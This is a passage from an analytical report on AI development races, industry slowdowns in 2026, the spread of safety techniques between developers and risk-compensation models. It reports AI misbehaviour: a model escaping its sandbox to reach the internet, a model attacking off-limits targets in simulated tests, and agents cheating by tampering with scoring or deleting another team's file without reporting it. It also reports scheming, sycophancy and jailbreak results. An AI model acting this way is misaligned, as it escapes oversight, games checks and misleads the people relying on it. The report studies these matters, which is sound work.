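Gan also considers a less dangerous world, in which racing at full speed carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. A racing developer's hurdle is then 1.7% a month, which is about seven times the common rule's hurdle, rather than 33 times. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Gan does not calculate the effect of one developer's restraint in this case, but we can work out the part that comes from its own systems. If its rivals did not respond, the risk would fall from 25% to about 18.5%. That is 31% of the reduction under the common rule, compared with 20% in the more dangerous world. One developer's caution counts for more when the others are less likely to cause the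 catastrophe anyway, as with any independent hazards.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

Gan presents these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Gan took the 25% from another group of forecasters, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%.

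Nobody has measured κ, or how much a head start is worth. Gan chose the value that makes developers spend half their computing power on research. He therefore assumed that developers race hard and inferred how much they must gain from speed. No value of κ gives that result if the risk at full speed is below about 12%, because developers would then spend more than half on research even if a head start were worth nothing. The calibration also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months.

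The 69-month delay under the common rule is hard to take literally, because the developers in Gan's model ignore the revenue they would lose during it and no foreign competitor can overtake them. The rule with a 12-month limit is closer to what governments have discussed, and it lowers the risk by 28 percentage points instead of 69. Each developer also chooses one pace for the entire takeoff period, so it can't pause briefly, see what its rivals do and then decide whether to continue. Gan also holds safety spending fixed in all of these results.

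In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's model with a rising safety threshold, two firms choose how fast to advance. Gan summarises the main result as showing that firms can race forever when risk is low, but not when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

Information can make a race more dangerous when nobody has agreed to slow down, but firms also need it to keep an agreement. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more information means more risk, but the teams choose a safety level once and can't react to one another. When restraint has to last, each firm needs to know that the other has not secretly sped up.

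The models' results differ less on how the number of competitors affects racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among developers and finds that a more fragmented industry puts more of it into speed. In Gan's model, each additional developer brings its own computing power, and racing also increases with the number of developers, as long as the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on that number. Two developers would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research, three would devote 50%, and four would devote 95%, the most the model allows.

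### How people behave in a simulated race

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that competitors copy restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people in a game about developing technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback. The chance of this grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

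The researchers registered their two main hypotheses before they collected the data, and the results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than people facing 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was imitation, with a player's odds of choosing Unsafe nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it (regression coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.001). The effect in the paper's title was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048). In another, which left out the player's first choice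 in the game, the reduction was about a fifth and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe, being further ahead did not reduce risk-taking.

A player who chooses Safe sets an example but also lets a faster opponent move ahead. The imitation result and the weaker result on position both suggest that the example may lead the opponent to show some restraint. But an Unsafe choice could harm only the player who made it, so the experiment did not include a shared catastrophe. Each player also had a single opponent and saw that opponent's choice after every round. AI companies have several rivals and often learn about those rivals' training runs months later, if at all.

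### The calls to slow down in 2026

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described a September delay in training OpenAI's most powerful models, after an internal model got past security safeguards and reached the internet.

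On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the industry to develop models more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rivals endorsed it within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but thought the details needed work.

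Altman agreed in public and also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing beyond 2026, saying that the company had too much safety work to do. He promised to copy one of Amodei's measures by giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like the access employees have. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to this measure without waiting for anyone else. Altman's idea of pacing would still allow rapid progress, though "slower than it otherwise could be".

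Not every competitor approved. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies from one country would set the limits for everyone. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and suggested that if they did not, their appeals were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

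Developers found it harder to agree on a speed than on the need for one. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken his employees through three proposals under discussion in the industry. It predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get every frontier developer to accept the same one. The White House accord that six companies signed at the end of September set no limit on speed.

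Anthropic acted alone in the six-week delay it announced on 30 November. 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) reports that it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. It planned to use the time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

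Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei proposed that all companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model in this way. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. This fits Gan's model, in which a developer will accept much more delay under a common rule than alone.

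Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Lotz reports that they called for shared safety standards, but doesn't mention any new delay at OpenAI to match Anthropic's.

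The leaders of four companies have backed a slower pace, but only two of those companies have delayed training so far, more than two months apart and for different stated reasons. OpenAI was responding to a security failure. Amodei said Anthropic delayed training to hold itself to a higher standard, and denied that an incident had prompted the delay. In the statements Berkowitz quotes, Musk and Hassabis did not commit their companies to delaying a particular model.

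Even the agreement may not show that one developer influenced the others. It followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had given a dire warning about AI, and members of Congress were demanding action at the time. All four companies had reason to prefer a slowdown on their own terms to one designed by legislators. Rivals' reactions to the November delay will take longer to judge, because companies plan large training runs months in advance and seldom announce their schedules.

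### Does a pause hand the lead to careless developers?

In Gan's model, a short pause only slightly reduces a developer's chance of winning the commercial prize. If one of three evenly matched developers arrives six weeks late, its chance falls from 33% to 31%. A year's delay would reduce it to 17%. The benefit of a short pause is also small. If one developer slowed its research enough to arrive six weeks later, and its rivals didn't respond, total risk would fall by about one percentage point from 75%. If all three did so, it would fall by about three points. These figures leave out whatever Anthropic's reassigned staff achieve, which may matter more than the six-week delay.

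Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, so investors did not treat the announcement as giving up Anthropic's position. But one morning's price is weak evidence of who will lead the industry in a year. Amodei considers six weeks a real sacrifice because leading American developers are usually only a few months apart.

Whether losing some of its lead would make the world less safe depends on how careful the developer is compared with its rivals. Suppose the first powerful system decides the outcome. Suppose also that a careful developer has a 40% chance of arriving first and a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does, while its rivals' systems carry a 10% risk. Total risk is then 6.8%. If a pause reduces the careful developer's chance of arriving first to 30% and changes nothing else, total risk rises to 7.6%. The pause reduces total risk only if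 it also persuades the rivals to become safer, enough to bring their risk below about 8.9%.

Now suppose that without the pause, the careful developer's next system would be as dangerous as the others, and the extra time reduces its risk from 10% to 2%. Total risk then falls from 10% to 7.6%, even though the developer's chance of arriving first is as low as in the first case. People who warn against handing over the lead usually have the first case in mind. Anthropic's stated reasons for its delay are closer to the second, because it wanted more time to secure and align the model it was about to train. If each developer's system poses a separate danger and no system can stop the others, losing the lead does not by itself raise total risk.

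A careful company could also lose influence over the others, although Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent when the careful company is behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that if a company in second or joint first place can still raise standards, its influence is a weaker reason to keep racing, especially for someone who thinks, as Mowshowitz does, that even the best current standards are far too low.

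The argument about careless successors is stronger for China. Berkowitz found no comparable change of mind among Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far companies in democracies can slow down together. He wrote in September that if they gave up more than that lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. The best Chinese models trail by months, so this limit would rule out anything like the 51 extra months of Gan's unlimited common rule. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would probably fit within the lead, but repeated waits would use it up unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

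## Which safety techniques have spread from one developer to others?

A developer that slows down or falls behind can still make its rivals' systems safer if they copy its methods, which is part of Amodei's case for the race to the top. Several techniques have spread this way, some to China. Most of these also made models more useful or cheaper to train, so rivals had reasons to copy them that had little to do with safety. Examples are much harder to find among measures that only cost money.

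### Training on human feedback

To train a model on human feedback, a developer shows people pairs of outputs and asks which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, described this method in 2017. They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a goal that is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They hoped to solve the safety problem that a system pursuing a badly defined goal may do something nobody wanted.

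The method took about five years to reach commercial chatbots. OpenAI applied it to summarising text in 2020 and to following instructions in early 2022. Anthropic and DeepMind described their own versions later in 2022, Meta documented it for Llama 2 in July 2023, and Alibaba did so for its first Qwen models that September. The other large developers followed less than two years after OpenAI showed that the method worked for general instructions. They had a strong commercial reason to adopt it, because the training made chatbots far more useful.

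### Training on written principles

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic replaced many of them with a short list of written principles. The model first answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, an AI model picks which of two answers better fits the principles, and training continues as it would with human feedback. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) estimates that about ten principles replace thousands of human labels.

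Google had a version of Anthropic's constitutional approach within a year of Anthropic's December 2022 paper. Google's December 2023 report on the first Gemini models describes producing safety training data with a method inspired by Anthropic's, using Google's own content policies as the principles. Google noticed no loss of helpfulness. DeepSeek followed in December 2024. According to *Primers • DeepSeek V3*, it used the constitutional approach for general questions whose answers are hard to check, with the model's own votes as feedback. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a similar method, in which the model compares its own answers using written criteria. Some of the criteria express the company's values, and others discourage tricks that earn a high score without a good answer.

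These companies copied a procedure, but each wrote its own principles. DeepSeek reported better results in subjective evaluations, which is a gain in quality but not necessarily in safety. A developer could use the same procedure to make a model more concise or more entertaining. The procedure may therefore reduce a rival's risk much less than it reduced the inventor's.

The technique can also improve the product. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds that models trained on AI feedback are less harmful, reason better on some tasks and invent fewer facts than models trained on human feedback alone. Small models seem to benefit less. When *Constitution or Collapse?* repeated the procedure on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks succeeded about 41% less often, but helpfulness scores fell by about 10%. The model also showed signs of collapse, in which a model trained on its own output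 degenerates. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested only the self-criticism step, on four small models. Those built on Llama, including a version of DeepSeek-R1, became much less harmful, while Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen improved less.

OpenAI published a related technique, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. Anthropic's original method used the principles to produce and grade training examples, while OpenAI's teaches the model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about the relevant ones before it answers. OpenAI reported that its models became harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) and also refused fewer harmless requests, which paying customers appreciate. By April 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in China had trained versions of DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 examples of similar safety reasoning.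 These researchers didn't work for DeepSeek, and people who download the original model don't get their improvements.

### Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Classifiers work alongside the model, so a developer can add one without retraining the model. OpenAI offered a free one to outside programmers in 2022. Meta released the weights of its Llama Guard in December 2023, and Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, which covers 119 languages, in September 2025. Businesses that build chatbots want to avoid embarrassing output, so a good classifier also helps a developer sell its main model.

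Anthropic developed a stricter, more compute-intensive kind of classifier to stop its models from helping with weapons. It described these constitutional classifiers in January 2025. They learn from artificial examples based on a list of allowed and forbidden content. In Anthropic's tests, they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but running the model took about 24% more computing. Anthropic first used such classifiers as a required safeguard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI introduced a two-stage screen for dangerous biology with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI also had classifiers against hacking, which Britain's AI Security Institute switched off to see what GPT-6 Astra would attempt without them.

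DeepSeek screens conversations on its own R1 service. It checks each user message against a list of keywords, then sends suspicious conversations to a model that reviews them under written instructions. The screen doesn't cover downloaded copies of R1, so a developer that has adopted the technique may still protect only some of its users.

### Shared tools for testing and for looking inside models

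The British institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, in May 2024. It provides a common format for setting tasks, running models on them and scoring the results, so one organisation can repeat another's test without rebuilding it. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool built on Inspect. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri as an open-source framework in which AI agents create test environments for other models. One model invents a situation and plays the user and the computer systems, and another judges how the tested model behaved.

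The institute then used Petri to test a model from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, less than a year after Anthropic released the tool. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the test, which checked before the model's release whether it would attack targets that were off limits. Petri simulated every action, so the model could not damage a real system.

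Google DeepMind did something similar for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In July 2024 it released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, some of which people can recognise, such as a reference to a particular city. Training hundreds of them takes more computing power than most universities can spare. In October 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai produced a similar collection for a Llama model.

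A research tool can be widely used without making models safer. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that simpler methods did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and it made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The company still released a second version of Gemma Scope, its set of interpretability tools, that December. These tools help outside researchers but give rival developers little they could build into a product.

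### When developers test each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Both relaxed some of their external safeguards so that the tests would measure the behavior of the models themselves. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the best of the tested models at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini generally resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude models. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. In tests for scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

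Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 raised concerns about misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, agreeing with or flattering users too readily.

It is less clear that the exercise changed anyone's models. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of unusual situations, including whistleblowing, because they covered areas it didn't normally prioritise. It also pointed to GPT-5, which was less sycophantic and harder to misuse, but that model came out before the results did. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its existing research priorities, so the tests may have confirmed its plans more than they changed them. VentureBeat reports that the companies also wanted to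 help businesses choose between models.

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies nearly made a more formal arrangement in 2026. A summary of that report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each would test the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Both promised not to keep the other's data. According to Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026), the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons.

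Ehsan suggests several reasons a company might withdraw. It would show a competitor where its model fails, and the competitor could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. A rival's written warning would also make the model's release harder to defend in court. The promise not to keep data would have eased only the worry about copying. Even if the companies had signed, they would have found problems only in models that the public was already using.

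In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027.

### How uneven are the results?

Rates of cheating still differ greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large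 file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least of the 20 tested. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot AI were among the worst, though Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated even more. These figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

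If people gave half of their tasks to the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and half to the worst, Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents would cheat in 31.8% of runs. Eliminating Astra's remaining cheating would lower that rate by only 0.4 percentage points. If Google reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating to the level of Gemini 4 Neon's, the rate would fall to 4.4%. Spreading existing methods to the worst models would therefore reduce cheating far more than perfecting the best one, if those methods work there.

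The gap between developers does not by itself show that techniques fail to spread, because Google's own two models are nearly 55 points apart, and Google could presumably have used the same methods for both. Gemini 3.8 Flash is an earlier model from Google's faster and cheaper line, so Google may have learned something since, spent less on training it to behave, or found that the methods worked less well on it. The tracker measures behaviour and doesn't record which training methods each developer used. These are also its first results, so they can't show whether the gap between developers is growing or shrinking.

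The size of the gap also depends on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin 2026) reports that all five frontier models the British institute tested in July 2026 cheated on hacking tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis 2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more when told not to. CAISI warns that its counts of cheating depend on what its detection tool picks up and do not measure a model's behaviour in absolute terms. Gray Swan ran every model through the same scenarios, so its ranking is more informative than a comparison across different tests, but its 0.8% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra does not measure how often the model would cheat in a real office.

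### Copying or independent discovery?

Two companies can use the same technique without one having learned it from the other. The evidence of influence is strongest for shared software, since the British institute could not have run Petri if nobody had built it. There is also good evidence for constitutional AI, because Google and DeepSeek credited Anthropic's method. Even so, if Google would have developed its own version a year later, Anthropic's paper gave Google only one extra year of whatever safety the method provides.

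The history of sparse autoencoders shows how one company can get too much credit for a technique. In September 2023, a small group of independent and academic researchers showed that sparse autoencoders could find understandable patterns in language models. Anthropic published its own influential results the next month and later applied the method to a much larger model, but other researchers would have had the basic idea without Anthropic.

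The causes are harder to separate for classifiers. OpenAI introduced its biology screen soon after Anthropic's, but it had been running simpler classifiers for years and faced the same danger from its own models. In China, rules in force since August 2023 make providers responsible for what their AI services generate, so DeepSeek would have needed some kind of screen even if no American company had published one. Deliberative alignment is an intermediate case. OpenAI compared its method with Anthropic's earlier work, but the method solved a different part of the problem.

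Missing documentation is weak evidence that a company has rejected a technique. DeepSeek publishes a general explanation of its training methods for users, but Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores AI companies' openness, gives it zero in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report* for disclosing which public datasets it used. A company that reveals so little about its data may also leave safety methods out of its documentation. Conversely, a developer can report a well-regarded technique after using it only lightly.

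### Why some measures stay at home

The techniques that spread furthest were easy for other developers to copy, improved their products, or both. Techniques also spread more easily when the inventor published enough detail for others to repeat the work and when adopters could quickly see whether the technique had worked.

| Measure | Cost to a rival | Benefit to its products | What the rival can obtain |
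|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Moderate, mostly paying people to compare answers | Very large | Full method |
| Constitutional AI | Low | Better answers and fewer human labels | Full method and sample principles |
| Inspect and Petri | Low | Indirect, through earlier discovery of faults | The software itself |
| Weapons classifiers | Extra computing and some wrongly refused requests | Small | Method, but not Anthropic's trained classifiers |
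| Protecting weights from state hackers | Very high | Hardly visible to customers | General guidance |
| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | Staff time, computing and slower research | Hardly visible to customers | Partial descriptions |

No single condition is enough for a technique to spread. Gemma Scope was free and well documented, but it didn't obviously improve anyone's product, and mainly researchers adopted it. Training with human feedback was never especially cheap, but it spread to every large developer because it was profitable.

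Security and internal monitoring meet hardly any of these conditions. A company can't publish every detail of its defences without helping attackers. Customers don't notice whether a company monitors the agents its own researchers use, and outsiders can't easily check. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from AI research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not deployed safeguards on their internal use of AI. If so, some of these measures are incomplete even at the companies that know most about them.

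A developer can make a safety measure easier for others to adopt by reducing its drawbacks. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new design for its weapons classifiers that used about a fortieth of the computing power of its simpler baseline and rarely blocked harmless requests. A rival would give up much less by copying this version than the 2025 one, but it would still have to train its own classifiers.

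## Can extra risk-taking cancel the gain from a shared safety technique?

A rival that copies a cheap classifier pays less of the safety tax, the extra cost of building a safe system. Jensen and colleagues credit this idea to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A developer whose safety tax falls can build the system it had already planned at a lower risk, or build a more powerful system at the risk it was already willing to take.

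Choosing the more powerful system is risk compensation. The idea became famous in 1975, when economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset car safety improvements by driving more dangerously. His result is heavily contested. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk compensation*, a reanalysis of his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates from before the safety rules existed. Later studies found the effect in many settings, but it generally cancelled less than half of the direct benefit.

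Racing drivers seem to offset safety improvements with extra risk much more than ordinary drivers do. Going slightly faster can win a race, while driving recklessly saves a commuter only a few minutes. Whether AI developers behave more like racing drivers or commuters depends on how much they would gain from more capable systems and how much fear of an accident is holding them back.

### One developer without rivals

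Competition is not necessary for risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation*, which Trammell (2024) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows this with a model of a single developer. Other people do an amount of safety work S, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The probability that the system causes no catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

The probability that everyone survives is e^(−C/S), which falls with capability (C) and rises with safety work (S). The developer's payoff is C + k if everyone survives and zero if there is a catastrophe, so k measures how much better the developer considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The developer's expected payoff is e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

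Each extra unit of capability raises the payoff from survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k. Substituting this into the first formula gives the probability of survival that the developer ends up choosing:

P = e^(−1 + k/S)

If k is positive, this probability falls as S rises. With k = 1 and S = 2, the developer chooses a capability of 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. If safety work doubles to 4 and the developer keeps the same system, the chance rises to 78%. But the developer now prefers a capability of 3, which lowers the chance of survival to 47%, less than before the safety work doubled.

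The developer is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, because the greater benefit if all goes well outweighs the greater danger. But people who share the danger and get little of the benefit are worse off.

The result depends on k. If the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If it considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe, safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell considers a positive k more typical. In that case, a developer facing very poor safety (S no greater than k) deploys nothing, so survival is certain.

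Early aviation shows how safety work can increase accidents in this way. Making aeroplanes safer made mass air travel possible. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now.

### What if capability has a limit?

After flying became common, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight. Airlines had little to gain by giving up this added safety, since even the most reckless flight would save passengers only a little time and money. Trammell represents this with an upper limit on C. A developer at that limit cannot use further safety improvements to build anything more powerful.

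The table continues the example with k = 1 and adds a limit of 3.

| Safety work S | Survival if capability stays at 1 | Survival with no limit | Survival with a limit of 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 85% | 43% | 61% |
| 12 | 92% | 40% | 78% |

With the limit, the chance of survival falls at first and then recovers. Safety work has to triple, from 2 to 6, before the world is as safe as it was at the start. In reality the shift from decline to recovery would be more gradual, because developers would probably become a little more daring with every improvement, even close to the limit.

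Risk compensation is therefore strongest when fear of an accident keeps developers far below what they would otherwise build. A commenter on the post objected that AI companies were showing no such restraint. If they already go as fast as they can regardless of the danger, a safety technique cannot make them go faster, and its full benefit remains. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports this view of the companies, citing the closure of safety teams at major AI labs as evidence that they were minimising the safety tax.

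Trammell largely accepted the objection for the systems of 2024 but expected restraint to increase as AI became more dangerous. Restraint has since increased. In 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training. Those decisions lowered the immediate danger, but they also mean a new safety technique could now lead a company to go ahead with something it would otherwise have held back.

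The chance of survival depends on how well a developer thinks a technique works, as well as on how well it actually works. If the developer in the example thinks twice as much safety work has been done as actually has, it chooses a capability of 3 when S is 2, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. A technique that looks better than it is can therefore do more harm than one known to be weak.

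Trammell concludes from the model that the best safety work protects the moderately capable systems that companies were going to release anyway, without making it much safer to release the far more powerful ones they were holding back. It also helps if developers need a long time to respond by taking more risks, since total risk is lower until they do.

### When developers compete

Competition gives a company another reason to use a safety improvement to increase performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool for exploring this problem. Modeling Cooperation, which built it with Trager, explains the model with a curve showing the best performance a company can achieve at each level of safety. A breakthrough that everyone shares makes a system of any given performance safer, but it also lets each company build a system that performs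 better at the old level of risk. A company that chooses not to do this may lose to one that does.

A simplified example shows why the size of the breakthrough matters. Suppose competition leads every company to accept a 10% risk of disaster, each unit of performance adds 0.2 percentage points of risk, and no company can yet build a system above 100 units. The companies stop at 50 units. If a shared technique halves the risk per unit, they go on to 100 units and the risk is still 10%, so the added performance cancels the whole safety gain. If the technique cuts the risk per unit to a quarter, they still stop at 100 units because they can't build anything more powerful, and the risk falls to 5%.

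Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. Companies that cared nothing for safety would have started at the boundary, at 100 units and a 20% risk, and even the weaker technique would have halved their risk. A small improvement may therefore reduce risk most at the least careful companies. Extra risk-taking is most likely to cancel the gain at companies that are already somewhat careful, because they have been limiting performance and can now increase it.

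A shared improvement can raise total risk in this model, but Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice. For that to happen, the improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and one particular formula would have to determine who wins the competition. Trammell's model without a limit also assumes that safety work helps at every level of capability, which partly explains why its result is so extreme. Many real techniques are narrower. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about pathogens does little to make it safer to release a system that can automate AI research.

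A safety technique can also move the performance boundary by helping researchers discover better ways to build AI. Companies at the boundary will then advance too and lose some of the safety gain, though probably less than companies that were holding back.

Customers can instead push an AI company to invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which businesses build on an AI company's model and pay some of the costs of its failures, so they will pay more for a safer model. Competition among those businesses generally leads the AI company to invest more in safety. This incentive applies to failures that customers notice and pay for, such as a chatbot giving their clients bad information. It gives a company much less reason to prevent a catastrophe whose costs would fall mostly on other people.

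### Can faster safety research encourage restraint?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress favors restraint by the two firms. If the safety threshold, above which the leading firm's system is dangerous, rises faster, restraint is an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions and racing is an equilibrium under a narrower range.

This is because firms give up less profit by holding back when safety research moves quickly. A firm that pauses waits less time for the threshold to catch up, and firms that advance with the threshold can still grow at a good pace. Suppose that two equally advanced firms would increase their profits by 5% a year if both raced at full speed, and that the hazard above the threshold is constant. If the threshold rises at a fifth of the firms' top speed, both do better by keeping to it than by racing forever, provided the hazard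 is above 4% a year. If it rises at four-fifths of their top speed, the hazard only has to be above 1% a year.

Faster safety research does not guarantee that firms will wait instead of racing. In the version of the model where danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of danger even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Each firm may race because it expects the other to. But a steady flow of shared safety research could reduce risk by more than its direct effect if it made firms willing to wait for the next result.

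### Is it better to help one developer?

A government or cloud company could help one developer, for example with cheaper computing power, instead of spreading the help among all developers. In Jensen and colleagues' model, safety may become more expensive as performance rises. The size of that effect, θ, represents the safety tax.

Cheaper computing can raise or lower a developer's risk, because it pays for more performance as well as more safety. Suppose a developer has a 10% risk, and its safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. If it doubles the computing power spent on each, its risk falls to 8.5% when θ is 0.5 but rises to 13.6% when θ is 2. When the safety tax is high, the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety spending removes.

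A large enough subsidy for one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because the others can no longer compete and the winner can be careful without losing its lead. This works less well if developers also want better performance for its own sake. When the safety tax is fairly high, a modest subsidy is best given to the developer that is already better at producing performance, since helping the weaker one brings them closer together and leads both to be less careful. When the tax is low and the developers' risks are independent, it is better to help the weaker one. When the tax is very high, giving no subsidy at all is best in the paper's numerical example.

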